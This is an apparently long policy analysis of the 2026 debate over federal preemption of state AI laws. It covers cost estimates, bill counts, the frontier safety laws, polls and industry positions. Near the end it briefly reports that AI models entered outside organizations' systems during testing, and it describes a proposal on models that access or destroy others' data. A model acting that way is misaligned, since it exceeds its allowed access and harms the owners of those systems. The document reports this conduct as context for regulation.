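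Arnon also cites a survey in which 26.4% of workers used generative AI at work in late 2024, a somewhat faster start than earlier technologies had. States enacted 99 AI laws that year, according to MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025). Many of these laws had barely taken effect, and adoption might have been faster without them. Still, the survey makes it hard to believe that businesses need preemption to get any benefit from AI.

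In a "very preliminary" analysis, Arnon's group estimated that AI as a whole could reduce federal deficits by $400 billion from 2026 to 2035. CCIA's figure for preemption alone is 50% larger. The two measures differ somewhat, since deficits also depend on spending, but the fiscal benefit of removing one obstacle to AI should not exceed that of AI as a whole.

Adding the Penn Wharton forecast to CBO's baseline may also count some gains from AI twice, because the baseline may already include them. Third Way's *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget* reports that CBO expects AI to raise productivity and revenue modestly.

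### Recomputing the total

Five months earlier, CCIA's *AI Adoption Drives Cost-Effective Broadband Buildout* (2025) had used a less extreme assumption. In it, Wagener wrote that conflicting state laws "could cut adoption rates roughly in half". He offered no evidence for that figure either, but it implies that about half of AI's benefits would occur even without preemption. The table below applies that figure and the 20% increase in adoption that he assumed for federal contractors to the November estimate.

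| Effect of preemption | Added revenue | Contract savings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produces all of AI's forecast gain (CCIA) | $561 billion | $39 billion | $600 billion |
| Produces half of the gain | $280 billion | $39 billion | About $320 billion |
| The same, with contract savings also halved | $280 billion | $20 billion | About $300 billion |
| Adds 20% to a gain that would happen anyway | $112 billion | $39 billion | About $151 billion |

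Halving the adoption effect therefore removes nearly half the total, and using the 20% consistently removes three-quarters. None of these totals is a reliable forecast, because nobody has measured how state laws affect adoption, and the true figure could be close to zero. Broadband Breakfast also points out that the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions and is not independent.

The total also depends on the method. Six months earlier, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) had put the savings at up to $269 billion. It assumed that AI would add 0.4 percentage points to growth every year, but it counted a flat $120 billion of extra output each year. In November, Wagener used the better method of letting the gains build up from year to year. This more than doubled the total, even though he had lowered the forecast to about 0.15 points a year.

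He calls the November estimate conservative because it uses the lowest of four forecasts of AI's economic impact, but a low forecast doesn't make the assumption about preemption cautious. He suggests that Congress could use the money to send every adult citizen a $2,500 check. If most of the revenue would arrive anyway, those checks would mostly add to the deficit.

The estimate also leaves out any losses the state laws might prevent, such as those from fraud or accidents. A full comparison would subtract those benefits from the gains of preemption.

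### What the bill counts include

Wagener supports the claim of a patchwork by citing 1,134 bills "to regulate AI" introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. These figures come from National Conference of State Legislatures data last updated on July 10, 2025. None of the 131 laws was a frontier safety law, because Governor Newsom did not sign the first of those, SB 53, until September.

Most AI laws from that year do not regulate AI companies at all. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, had counted 136 by November 21, 2025:

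| What the law mainly does | Number of laws |
|---|---|
| Restricts deepfakes | 65 |
| Creates study groups, permits testing, or otherwise imposes no mandate | 26 |
| Regulates government use of AI | 19 |
| Puts duties on private companies in one industry or for one use, such as health insurance or companion chatbots | 21 |
| Puts broader duties on private developers or users of AI | 5 |

Only 26 of the laws, or 19%, impose specific mandates on private developers or businesses that use AI. SB 53 is the only one of the 26 that addresses frontier safety. Other trackers reach different totals because they define an AI law differently. The Transparency Coalition, which favors AI regulation, counted more than 70 laws around the same time, according to CFO Dive (2025).

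Frontier bills were also a small share of those introduced. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), a Future of Privacy Forum report, found 210 bills that could affect how private companies develop or use AI. It classed about six (2.9%) as bills on frontier or foundation models and about 11 (5.4%) as bills on AI safety. Together, these are about 17 bills, equal to 1.5% of the number in CCIA's count.

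State legislation looks less reassuring for companies in 2026, even though slightly fewer laws have passed. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) counted 109 new AI laws by July 1, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025. But *The AI Patchwork Emerges* (2026), an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, which had considered most earlier bills harmless, found many more bills that would impose substantial duties. Few of the new laws concern frontier safety. Illinois enacted SB 315, and of the frontier safety duties, Connecticut adopted only whistleblower protection for employees of frontier developers.

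No official count of companies covered by the frontier laws appears to exist. Crowell & Moring estimated that only a handful of models had passed the computing threshold by mid-2026. This suggests that the laws cover few developers, since each must have trained, or started training, at least one such model. The registration rules in New York and Illinois should give officials a better count in 2027.

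### Other estimates

The most prominent figures besides CCIA's concern Colorado's 2024 law on AI in important decisions, which the state replaced before it took effect. The Common Sense Institute, a research group that promotes free enterprise, projected that the law would cost the state 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in output by 2030. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, then used an economic model to extend the effects to the whole country. Crenshaw and Richards (2025), who wrote up the results for the Chamber, give two estimates of the jobs lost:

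- 92,000, if the law slowed small businesses' investment in AI by 0.17%;
- up to 713,000, along with $53.7 billion of GDP, if it reduced productivity by 1%.

The second estimate is nearly eight times the first, so the result depends mostly on which effect the modelers assume. Both are for a scenario in which every state has Colorado's rules, which amounts to a uniform national standard. The estimates therefore measure the cost of a strict law, not the cost of differences between states. A federal law with the same duties would cost just as much in this model.

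Crenshaw and Richards also report a survey in which 65% of small businesses worried about the costs of conflicting state and local AI laws. A third said they would use AI less if they faced rules like those in Colorado and California. The survey is useful evidence of what owners fear, but people often predict their own reactions poorly. The answers again don't separate the effects of strict laws from those of conflicting ones.

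Official analyses of state bills usually estimate what a bill will cost the government. For example, the estimate for an early version of California's auditor registry covered the agency's expenses but not those of auditors or developers. Assessments of regulations can include more about costs to businesses, but one prepared for California's attorney general in 2019 still covered only a single law, the state's privacy law. It put the initial cost of compliance at up to $55 billion, with a typical cost of $50,000 for a company with fewer than 20 employees.

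Privacy law is the closest comparison to a patchwork of state AI laws, because Congress has left both fields largely to the states. In *The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws* (2022), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that receives money from technology companies, projected that state privacy laws could cost out-of-state businesses $98 billion to $112 billion a year. The projection was not based on what companies actually spent under 50 different laws. Hyperdimensional describes a cheaper outcome, in which states settled on a few models for privacy law and companies generally treat the strictest as the national standard. Such a company pays to follow strict rules everywhere but does not have to build 50 compliance programs.

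### The case for small companies

Small companies have the strongest case that differing state laws hurt them, because many state laws on AI use don't exempt them. Engine, a group that represents start-ups, argues in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) that a company with users in a dozen states can face a dozen sets of obligations. Legislators introduced close to 100 chatbot bills in 34 states this year, and at least a dozen became law. Georgia's law covers chatbots built into other products. Oregon's lets individuals sue, and a lawsuit can ruin a small company even if the company wins.

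Engine's most extreme example is Tennessee's SB 1493, which it describes as making it a felony to knowingly train AI to provide emotional support. A start-up cannot easily train a separate model for one state, so it might have to change its product everywhere or leave Tennessee. If other states passed similar bans, preemption could preserve products that customers would otherwise lose.

The cost of complying with the remaining laws depends largely on how similar they are. Suppose a start-up sells a chatbot in 12 states and pays a lawyer $400 an hour. If the lawyer needs 40 hours to understand each law, the company pays $192,000. If the laws follow a common model and each one after the first takes only 10 hours, it pays $60,000. Brennen finds that most of the new chatbot laws build on those that California and New York enacted in 2025, which suggests a cost closer to the lower figure. But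 Republican and Democratic states disagree about age verification and parental supervision, and complying with those rules can require changes to the product as well as legal advice.

Some of this burden would remain under a single national law. National Law Review's *AI Legislation* (2026) describes a business that uses AI to screen job applicants, write to patients and decide on insurance coverage. The business may face three sets of rules at once, possibly all from the same state. Those rules differ because the activities differ, and Congress might well regulate the activities separately too.

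### Why the frontier laws cost less

The computing and revenue thresholds in the frontier laws, by contrast, exclude almost all small companies, and the three laws have much the same content. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that generally favors free markets, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for such a fast-changing technology.

Even on a generous estimate, compliance would cost a large developer a small share of its revenue. If a developer assigned ten people to the three state laws at $400,000 each, it would spend $4 million a year. That is 0.8% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold and 0.2% for one that earns $2 billion. An expensive audit could raise the figure, but only Illinois requires one.

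Engine objects that these laws still affect start-ups that build products on the largest models. Developers could pass on their costs, but in the $2 billion example, passing on all of them would raise prices by about 0.2%. A delayed model would hurt start-ups more, but SB 53 doesn't require official approval before a release, so a delay would mostly come from the developer's own safety commitments or unfinished paperwork. Start-ups may also benefit from the published reports, which help them judge a model before they build on it.

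### What a frontier-only federal law would remove

A federal law limited to frontier developers would mainly save money for companies that can already afford to comply. The FRONTIER Act's effects would depend on whether Congress has it override stricter state laws, as the July version might do to existing ones, or set a minimum that states can exceed, as Trahan has proposed.

| Cost | Frontier developers, under a ceiling | Frontier developers, under a floor | Small companies that use or sell AI |
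|---|---|---|---|
| Learning the rules | Falls, though some state rules remain | Little change, and one more law to learn | Little change |
| Duplicate paperwork | Mostly disappears | Mostly remains | No change |
| Real conflicts | None to remove among current frontier laws | None to remove | No change |
| Delayed or withdrawn products | Depends on how strict the federal duties are | The same, plus any stricter state rules | Changes only if it affects the models they buy |

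The bill would also add costs, mainly by requiring the largest developers to undergo outside assessments twice a year. These developers could therefore spend more on compliance overall even if Congress preempted all three state laws. Some duplicate reports could be eliminated without preemption. All three states already let developers use an equivalent federal reporting standard under certain conditions, and the states could agree on a common form.

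Small companies would still face state laws on chatbots, hiring, health care and other uses of AI, because the FRONTIER Act largely leaves those areas to the states. Those are also the laws that could plausibly slow AI adoption by ordinary businesses, and CCIA's estimate of $561 billion in added revenue depends on that effect. That estimate therefore gives Congress almost no reason to expect large budget savings from a law that covers only frontier AI.

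## Arguments for national and for state authority

Congress and the states would still have to settle who should write the rules even if complying with differing state laws cost frontier developers little. The Constitution allows either to do so. Congress may regulate interstate commerce, which includes the sale of AI models, and states have a general power to protect their residents' health and safety until Congress overrides it. The dispute is therefore about which level of government would regulate better and which one voters can hold to account.

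### Risks that cross state lines

In an interview in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026), Representative Trahan argued for federal rules on model development. A company trains a model once and sells access to it everywhere. If the model helps someone make a pathogen or attack a power grid, the damage will not stay in the state where the company trained it. Trahan concluded that uniform rules make sense at the stage where catastrophic risks originate. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican, opposes broad preemption, but he too told the December panel that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

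The effect of one state's AI rules on people in other states is a better argument for a federal minimum than for a limit on the states. People elsewhere may suffer from a model that a company trained carelessly in a state with no safety rules, but they mostly benefit if Illinois requires audits. A strict state rule harms them only if it makes a useful model worse, delays it or makes it unavailable, so evidence of such a case would be the strongest support for a limit.

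### Expertise and secret information

Trahan wants CAISI to become "the credible federal counterpart to the frontier labs". A state emergency agency cannot easily hire people who know how to test a model for biological dangers, and it has no access to the NSA's knowledge of cyberattacks. TechNet, an association of technology companies, put a version of this argument to voters in its *National Tracking Poll* (2025), and 68% agreed that state and local authorities may lack the knowledge to identify security vulnerabilities and should not set national security standards for AI.

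But none of the three state frontier laws requires state employees to test a model. To find out whether a company skipped a promised test, a state needs investigators and lawyers more than security clearances. The argument that states lack expertise would be much stronger against a state that set its own limit on model capabilities.

Federal agencies may also lack the expertise to oversee AI. Keith reports that Alan Butler of EPIC questioned whether existing agencies have the knowledge and coordination to do so. Federal testing can be compared with Illinois's audits after 2028, when the audits begin, if the federal government publishes enough information. If federal testers regularly find serious dangers that the auditors miss, that would support putting the federal government in charge of testing.

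### One large state and the rest of the country

One objection to state authority is that a voter in Ohio may use a model shaped by California law but cannot vote out California's legislators. TechNet polled two versions of this objection, each on about half of its sample. Sixty-four percent agreed that "individual states" should not control the development of AI products for the rest of the country, and 60% agreed when the question instead named large states like California or Texas.

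The objection that California's rules affect Ohioans who had no vote on them is more serious for some rules than for others. When a developer publishes a safety framework to comply with SB 53, Ohioans gain information and lose no choices. If California told developers how a model should answer political questions, it would be imposing its preferences on Ohio. New York and Illinois also adopted most of California's text through their own legislatures, so their residents did have a say. If no state acts, the decisions fall to a few companies, which Ohio voters cannot remove either. Congress could override a state rule that went too far without barring states from regulating frontier AI altogether.

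### Competition with China

Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), a January letter to Congress from a coalition of organizations, calls regulatory fragmentation a threat to national security. The coalition asks Congress to temporarily preempt certain state AI laws while it develops a lasting national framework. The coalition argues that AI may decide which country has the stronger economy and military, so the United States cannot let one state's rules delay its best models.

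The need for speed in competing with China does not by itself justify uniform national rules, because a single federal licensing system could slow developers more than three state disclosure laws do. Some rules that slow companies may also help the United States compete, for example by making it harder for foreign spies to steal model weights. AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), a poll for a group that favors stronger regulation, found that 70% of respondents supported mandatory cybersecurity protections for this purpose and 14% opposed them, after reading that the protections could slow development. Supporters of the China argument need an example of an important American model that a state law delayed, and CCIA's cost estimate does not include one.

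### What Congress has failed to do

Fiefia defends state lawmaking mainly by arguing that Congress has not acted. *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (Office of Senator Michael Moore, 2026) gives the example of Massachusetts, which passed a law similar to the federal Take It Down Act almost a year before Congress did. The federal act makes it a crime to share AI-generated sexual images of people without their consent.

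This argument is strongest against a moratorium that replaces state law with nothing. It weakens as Congress offers more, and it would largely disappear if Congress passed a strong law and kept it up to date. Both the June draft and the FRONTIER Act borrow much of their text from state laws, so state action has so far given Congress material to work with, though one might worry that it also lets Congress avoid the subject.

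A strong federal law may also be years away. At an October event covered in Broadband Breakfast's *Midterms Could Change the Politics of AI* (2026), Blair Levin of New York University predicted that Democrats would refuse a bill that broadly preempts state law, and that President Trump would refuse one that leaves state laws in place.

### States as laboratories

Fiefia called the states "laboratories of democracy". The idea comes from a 1932 dissent by Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote that a state could try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". Other states can avoid the experiments that fail, and Congress can copy the ones that work.

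Brandeis's condition fits rules on AI use better than rules on frontier models. If Oregon regulates chatbots badly, the damage falls mostly on Oregon, but a bad state rule on training frontier models could affect the whole country.

Colorado, the best example of a state correcting itself, responded quickly to criticism of its 2024 AI law by replacing it this year. According to Colorado Politics' *Survey* (2026), some people suspected that the 2024 law had helped drive Palantir's headquarters from Denver to Miami. Because that law never took effect, there is no evidence about whether its rules would have reduced discrimination.

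The three frontier laws are also too similar for a comparison to reveal much, except about the audit that only Illinois requires. If auditors there find broken promises that nobody discovers in California or New York, Congress will have good evidence for requiring audits nationally. A freeze that suspended the Illinois law would end the audits before their results were known.

### Attorneys general as a second enforcer

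In late 2025, 36 state attorneys general opposed a federal ban on state AI laws, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban*. State enforcement protects the public when federal officials lack the staff or the will to act. This protection matters more when the federal government depends on the companies' cooperation, as it does under the White House accord.

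Congress could keep state attorneys general as enforcers without keeping separate state rules. Both the June draft and the FRONTIER Act would let them enforce the federal duties, and Trahan says Congress could learn from their cases. But they cannot enforce a duty that Congress left out, and the June draft leaves out California's requirement for training-data summaries.

Supporters of one national policy can object that 50 attorneys general might interpret the same duty differently. Courts would settle many of those disagreements, though slowly. The value of letting states enforce the duty too would be clearest if federal officials knew of a serious violation and did nothing, and a state then proved it in court.

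### Whether three years is too long

Fiefia told the panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI." If Congress had begun a three-year freeze on state laws on AI development in December 2023, it would be ending now. California, New York and Illinois could not have enacted their frontier laws, and states would still have been barred from responding when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview.

Trahan answers that the time limit would force Congress to return to the subject, unlike Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996 and has never had to reevaluate. Congress could also pass new rules during the three years. But this Congress has not yet passed a frontier AI law, so the states would be relying on a body that has acted more slowly than they have.

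A federal agency with the power to update the rules would address Fiefia's argument better than an expiry date would. The FRONTIER Act would give its Under Secretary some of that power, but the Act's limits on state law would be permanent.

### The letter from 203 state lawmakers

On June 16, 2026, 203 legislators from 42 states sent Congress a letter asking it to reject the preemption clause in the Great American AI Act. Moore, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Louis Blessing, an Ohio Republican, led the effort. Moore's office counts 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent among the signers. ARI, which campaigns against the clause, helped organize and write the letter.

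The lawmakers made three main objections in the full text, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published. They argued that freezing state law during rapid change defeats the purpose of letting states experiment with policy. They warned that the clause could remove rules against training models on copyrighted works or child abuse material and against building models that discriminate. They also expected technology companies to use the clause in court against laws that Congress had not meant to displace.

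The lawmakers also wrote that the draft would override state laws without a federal framework to replace them. This overstates the gap in the draft as a whole, which would have required frameworks, incident reports and audits from the largest developers. But the criticism is fair for the examples they chose, because none of those requirements would keep copyrighted works out of training data or prevent a hiring model from discriminating.

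The letter is good evidence that opposition crosses party lines, but weak evidence of how most state legislators feel. The signers are fewer than 3% of the roughly 7,400 state legislators, and they chose to sign. Twenty-eight came from Vermont and only one from California, whose laws were most at risk. Some signers, such as Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, also had a personal stake.

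A year earlier, 260 lawmakers from all 50 states had signed a letter against the ten-year moratorium, according to Public Citizen's *Congress Should Heed State Lawmakers’ Request to Oppose AI Preemption*. The 2026 letter had fewer signers, but this does not show that opposition fell, because the newer proposal was narrower and the organizers had only 12 days between the draft's release and the letter.

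### Two ways to divide the work

Fiefia and Trahan both favor dividing authority between the federal government and the states, but they would assign many rules to different levels of government. Fiefia divides the field by type of harm. The federal government would handle catastrophic risk, and the states would keep subjects such as child safety, deepfakes and fraud. In June, Trahan divided it by stage. Congress would regulate how companies develop models, and the states would regulate what happens once a model is released.

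| Rule | Divided by harm (Fiefia) | Divided by stage (Trahan) |
|---|---|---|
| Test a new model for help with biological weapons | Federal | Federal |
| Keep child abuse images out of training data | State | Federal |
| Cut off a customer who uses a released model to plan an attack on a power grid | Federal | State |
| Tell job applicants that a model ranked them | State | State |

The case for regulating development nationally and use by state is that companies develop a model once for the whole country, while people use it locally. A landlord in Denver who screens tenants with a model affects people in Denver. But many local harms start in development, so a state that bans chatbots that encourage self-harm may in effect be regulating their training too. Trahan admits that a clean line is "genuinely difficult" to draw, but notes that many laws already distinguish developers from the businesses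 that use their models.

Dividing authority by harm avoids the problem that worried the 203 lawmakers, because ordinary harms stay with the states at every stage. Its weakness is that the same defect can cause both small and large harms. A model that helps criminals steal $10,000 from one bank customer might also help them disable the bank. A state rule against helping with such thefts would then overlap with a federal rule against helping to disable banks.

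The FRONTIER Act moved closer to Fiefia's approach by limiting state rules mainly on subjects connected with catastrophic risk. This narrower preemption may also be easier to pass. At the October event, Evan Swarztrauber, a policy consultant and former federal adviser, said broad preemption was not politically viable but preemption limited to safety testing could be. Joel Thayer of the Digital Progress Institute was less hopeful, because people now call even narrow proposals a gift to big technology companies before discussing what they would do.

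### A floor as high as the strongest state law

Butler wants Congress to match the strongest protections in state law and leave states free to go further, so that they could respond if the federal rules proved too weak. Trahan also wants demanding federal rules, but she said in June that she would preempt state law, though only in exchange for "the strongest possible federal standard".

Suppose Congress adopted a 72-hour reporting deadline, Illinois's annual audit and California's right for whistleblowers to sue. At first no state would require more, so developers could follow one set of rules everywhere. Suppose that a year later, after an accident, New York shortened its deadline to 48 hours and Illinois began to require two audits a year. If the federal law were a floor, both changes would be valid, and developers would have to follow different rules again. If it were a ceiling, neither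 change would take effect, and both states would have to persuade Congress to tighten the federal law.

Congress sets a federal minimum wage, and more than half the states require higher pay. The gap between the lowest and highest state minimums grew because Congress left the federal rate unchanged for more than 15 years after 2009. If Congress set minimum standards for AI and did not update them, state requirements would probably diverge in the same way.

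Matt Schruers of CCIA told the December panel that what matters is "a harmonized national approach", not preemption in itself. A high federal floor might achieve most of that, since three states that were free to differ wrote nearly the same frontier law. But a floor cannot guarantee harmony, and a company planning several years ahead may want that guarantee. Schruers also worried that states would define AI products differently. Congress could address that by setting the definitions while leaving states free to impose stricter duties. If states rarely exceeded such a floor, the practical case for a ceiling would be weak.

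### What the polls asked

Organizations on both sides have paid for polls, including TechNet, which supports a single national policy, and Demand Progress, a progressive group that campaigns against preemption (*National AI Toplines*, 2025). Toscano and Stone (*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) present a survey by the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group that has also warned against preemption. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) and Fox News (*Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, 2026) have also sponsored polls but do not lobby on the question.

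| Sponsor | Date and sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TechNet | November 22–24, 2025; 1,978 registered voters | One national policy, or "50 individual states mandating their own"? | 71% national, 29% states |
| Demand Progress | November 24–25, 2025; 2,257 likely voters | Should states be allowed to make their own AI laws? | 52% yes, 35% no |
| Demand Progress | Same poll; 1,529 answers | A federal minimum that states may exceed, or a single standard that they may not? | 53% minimum, 34% single standard |
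| Institute for Family Studies (Toscano and Stone) | Published January 2026; almost 6,200 people | Should states be free to regulate AI use in businesses and at home? | 62% yes |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February 17–March 20, 2026; 1,330 adults | Who should "take the lead" on regulating AI? | 52% federal, 15% states, 33% not sure |
| Fox News | May 15–18, 2026; 1,002 registered voters | Who should have a great deal of responsibility? | 54% technology industry, 51% federal, 39% states |
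| AI Policy Institute | June 10–11, 2026; 1,007 likely voters | May states regulate AI? | 50% until Congress acts, 20% yes, 16% no, 14% not sure |

### How wording changes the answer

TechNet and Demand Progress polled voters in the same week. In TechNet's poll, 71% supported a single national policy, but in Demand Progress's poll, only 34% chose a single standard that states could not exceed. TechNet's question had no middle or "not sure" option, and it described the alternative as 50 separate mandates. Demand Progress offered a federal minimum as an option, and most respondents chose it. However, its poll had first asked several questions that presented preemption as a Republican plan, which may have turned some respondents against preemption.

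Respondents to TechNet's poll did not clearly want to stop states from regulating AI. In another question, 70% agreed that national standards would be crucial and "can still allow states to address concerns related to their own residents". TechNet also repeated its main question after reminding respondents of more than 1,000 state bills and presenting arguments, mostly for a national standard. Support rose only from 71% to 75%, so the answer choices probably affected the result more than the arguments did.

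In the Demand Progress poll, whether more Republicans favored state authority or a single standard depended on the wording of the question. They favored letting states make their own AI laws by 47% to 41%, but preferred a single standard to a federal minimum by 46% to 38%. When the next question described a federal standard with transparency rules, they favored letting states add to it by 44% to 40%.

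The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) concludes that 70% want states to keep some authority, adding the 50% who would let states regulate until Congress acts to the 20% who would let them regulate without that limit. One could equally add the 50% to the 16% who would bar state regulation and conclude that 66% want state authority to end once Congress has acted.

Some poll sponsors use wording that encourages one answer. The Tech Oversight Project's *Obernolte and Trahan’s Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026) reports May polls in which 56% of 866 likely voters in Obernolte's district and 63% of 637 in Trahan's opposed efforts to "weaken" laws on catastrophic risk. Few people want to weaken a safety law, and the wording omits the federal duties that the proposal's sponsors offered in return.

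*On Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, found that 80% nationally favored a new federal agency to monitor and regulate AI. This doesn't necessarily mean they support preemption, because the poll question didn't mention the states, and someone who wants that agency may also want California to keep SB 53.

Poll results on China vary in the same way. In TechNet's poll, 69% were concerned that adversaries such as China could be winning the AI race, including 36% who were only "somewhat" concerned. In an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), slightly fewer than half of adults called competing with China extremely or very important for government AI policy. About eight in ten said the same of keeping AI under human control.

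The polls most consistently show support for more regulation. In Annenberg's June and July survey of 1,320 adults, 68% thought the government had done too little. The polls are much weaker evidence of who the public wants to regulate. In Annenberg's earlier survey, more than three times as many people wanted the federal government to lead as wanted the states to, but the federal government could lead without preventing states from regulating. A third of the respondents were not sure, which suggests that many voters have no firm view on who should lead.

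## Where industry associations, AI developers and investors stand

AI developers, trade associations and investors mostly say they want a national framework. They disagree about what it should require and what states should do until Congress passes one. OpenAI now supports mandatory audits and several state laws, while NetChoice, an association of online businesses, objected to the audits in the June federal draft. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has a large stake in OpenAI, helps fund an election group that opposes separate state rules.

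### How the associations received the federal proposals

Broadband Breakfast reports that the technology industry welcomed Executive Order 14365 in December 2025. The order threatened state laws and imposed no requirements on AI companies, so it gave the associations little to disagree about. CCIA also welcomed the White House framework of March 2026. CCIA's Matt Schruers said the framework showed the urgency of American leadership in AI, though Broadband Breakfast also quotes him warning that rules "not calibrated for risk may invite legal challenge".

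The June draft divided the associations because it combined limits on state law with mandatory audits. Hendrix names BSA and the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), another association of technology companies, among the draft's supporters. NetChoice's policy director, Patrick Hedger, told the Washington Examiner that the audits and data-sharing rules could put trade secrets and private records at risk. The concern is reasonable because auditors would have had full access to company records, staff and systems. Illinois's security rules for auditors are one way to reduce the risk.

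The FRONTIER Act narrowed the June draft's limits on state law and kept its audits. TechNet had called that draft a "constructive starting point". In July it welcomed the new bill as part of a continuing conversation but did not ask Congress to pass it. Rep. Lori Trahan's office published praise for the bill from nine organizations, none of which was a developer or a trade association. Their absence is weak evidence of industry opposition, since a Democratic sponsor may prefer to advertise support from safety groups.

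By December CCIA was questioning how audits would work. Keith reports that Schruers told the panel lawmakers first need to define what an audit would measure, and suggested using standards from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. His point is a good one about the FRONTIER Act's assessments of whether safeguards are adequate, because the bill gives no method for judging this. It matters less for Illinois's audits, which only check compliance.

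The U.S. Chamber of Commerce has a broader membership and makes a less specific request. In *Comments on AI Markup*, a letter about bills before a Senate committee in August, Crenshaw asked for a "workable national framework for businesses of all sizes". The letter concerned protections for young people, so it doesn't show whether the Chamber would accept audits of frontier developers.

### OpenAI's move toward mandatory rules

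In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI laws and offered to cooperate voluntarily with the federal government in return. Eighteen months later, OpenAI was asking Congress to regulate the company.

OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), published on June 3, proposed a federal framework based on what the state frontier laws have in common, with CAISI as the main federal institution. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, published on July 15, the company's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), described a strategy he called "reverse federalism", in which states pass laws that mirror one another, those laws become a national standard in practice, and Congress then writes the standard into federal law.

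Lehane said every state should adopt three elements: a safety framework with published risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. He thought states should not manage major national security risks or carry out technical reviews that federal experts are better equipped to do.

In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called on September 9 for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation" and urged Congress to act before adjourning. The rules would apply to the few well-resourced laboratories that build the most capable models. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, OpenAI's demands include testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluations before deployment. Lehane also wanted shared standards for when development should slow or stop.

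One of his proposals goes further than the state laws. If a developer's model broke into another organization's systems during training or testing, and materially accessed, altered or destroyed protected data there, the developer would have to notify that organization promptly in writing. Under the state laws, a break-in that injures nobody usually doesn't count as a critical safety incident.

The same post endorsed four California bills, and Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had declined to endorse some of them before:

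- SB 813, on independent organizations that assess AI risks;
- AB 1405, on standards for AI auditors;
- SB 1119, on companion chatbots used by children and teenagers;
- AB 1864, on screening by companies that make synthetic genes or the equipment to produce them.

All four bills had already passed the legislature, and Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 the same day, so the public endorsement can hardly have affected those two. Lehane also wrote that OpenAI had supported SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, but gave no dates. The timing matters because a company takes more of a risk by backing a bill before a close vote than by praising it afterward.

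The request for federal rules is stronger evidence of a change, because those rules would bind OpenAI. But Lehane named no federal bill that the company would support, and he left open whether states could go beyond a federal law. In July he wanted "a single national frontier safety regime", which suggests that they could not, but in September he wrote that harmonization "does not mean freezing requirements in place". The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) described OpenAI in June as favoring regulation only at the federal level.

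Lehane attributes the new endorsements to a recent jump in what models can do. Other explanations are possible, though they are inferences. *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026), a Reuters report in The Star, notes that models from OpenAI and other developers had recently entered outside systems during testing, which increased the pressure for regulation. It also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public, and new investors may prefer one known set of rules to a dispute over many. OpenAI already has to comply with the state laws, so a similar federal law would add less to its costs than it would have in 2025.

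### The other developers and Andreessen Horowitz

Anthropic wants stricter regulation than OpenAI does and supports the state laws in California and New York, according to the Los Angeles Times. In February 2026, it pledged $20 million to Public First, which supports candidates who favor stronger oversight.

Meta has spent money on the other side of the debate over state law. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reports that Meta planned to put $45 million into the American Technology Excellence Project and $20 million into a California super PAC. Gold's *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (2025) explains that the first group aims partly to counter state regulation of AI. xAI has instead challenged AI laws in court in California, Colorado and Minnesota, none of which is a frontier safety law.

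Google and Microsoft have made less visible moves. Google signed the September accord, but Microsoft did not. In July, Microsoft joined Nvidia and other companies in the Open Secure AI Alliance, which promised to build and share open tools for responsible AI, according to Tech Policy Press (2026). Joining such an alliance does not commit a company to any position on legislation.

Andreessen Horowitz acts mainly through Leading the Future, a network of election groups it helped found in August 2025. The network's nonprofit arm, Build American AI, opposes state rules and has urged Congress to adopt the March White House framework, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered*. Andreessen Horowitz probably shares the network's main aim, given how much it donates, though it may not agree with everything the network says.

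The table lists these positions. A dash means that the statements and actions described here do not show an organization's position, though it may have one.

| Organization | Preemption | Audits | Incident reporting | Testing before release | Liability | Latest dated statement or action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCIA | One national approach; ceiling or floor unstated | Define the standard first | – | – | – | Dec. 1, 2026 |
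| NetChoice | Uniform national framework | Objected to those in the June draft | Objected to the June draft's data sharing | – | Existing law already covers AI harms | June 2026 |
| TechNet | One national policy | – | – | Federal framework for security risks | – | July 2026 |
| BSA | Supported the June draft (three-year ceiling) | Part of that draft | Part of that draft | – | – | June 2026 |
| ITI | Supported the June draft (three-year ceiling) | Part of that draft | Part of that draft | – | – | June 2026 |
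| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | National framework; kind unstated | – | – | – | – | Aug. 2026 |
| OpenAI | National standard, with state laws until then; ceiling or floor unstated | Yes, mandatory | Yes, mandatory | Yes, led by the federal government | – | Sept. 9, 2026 |
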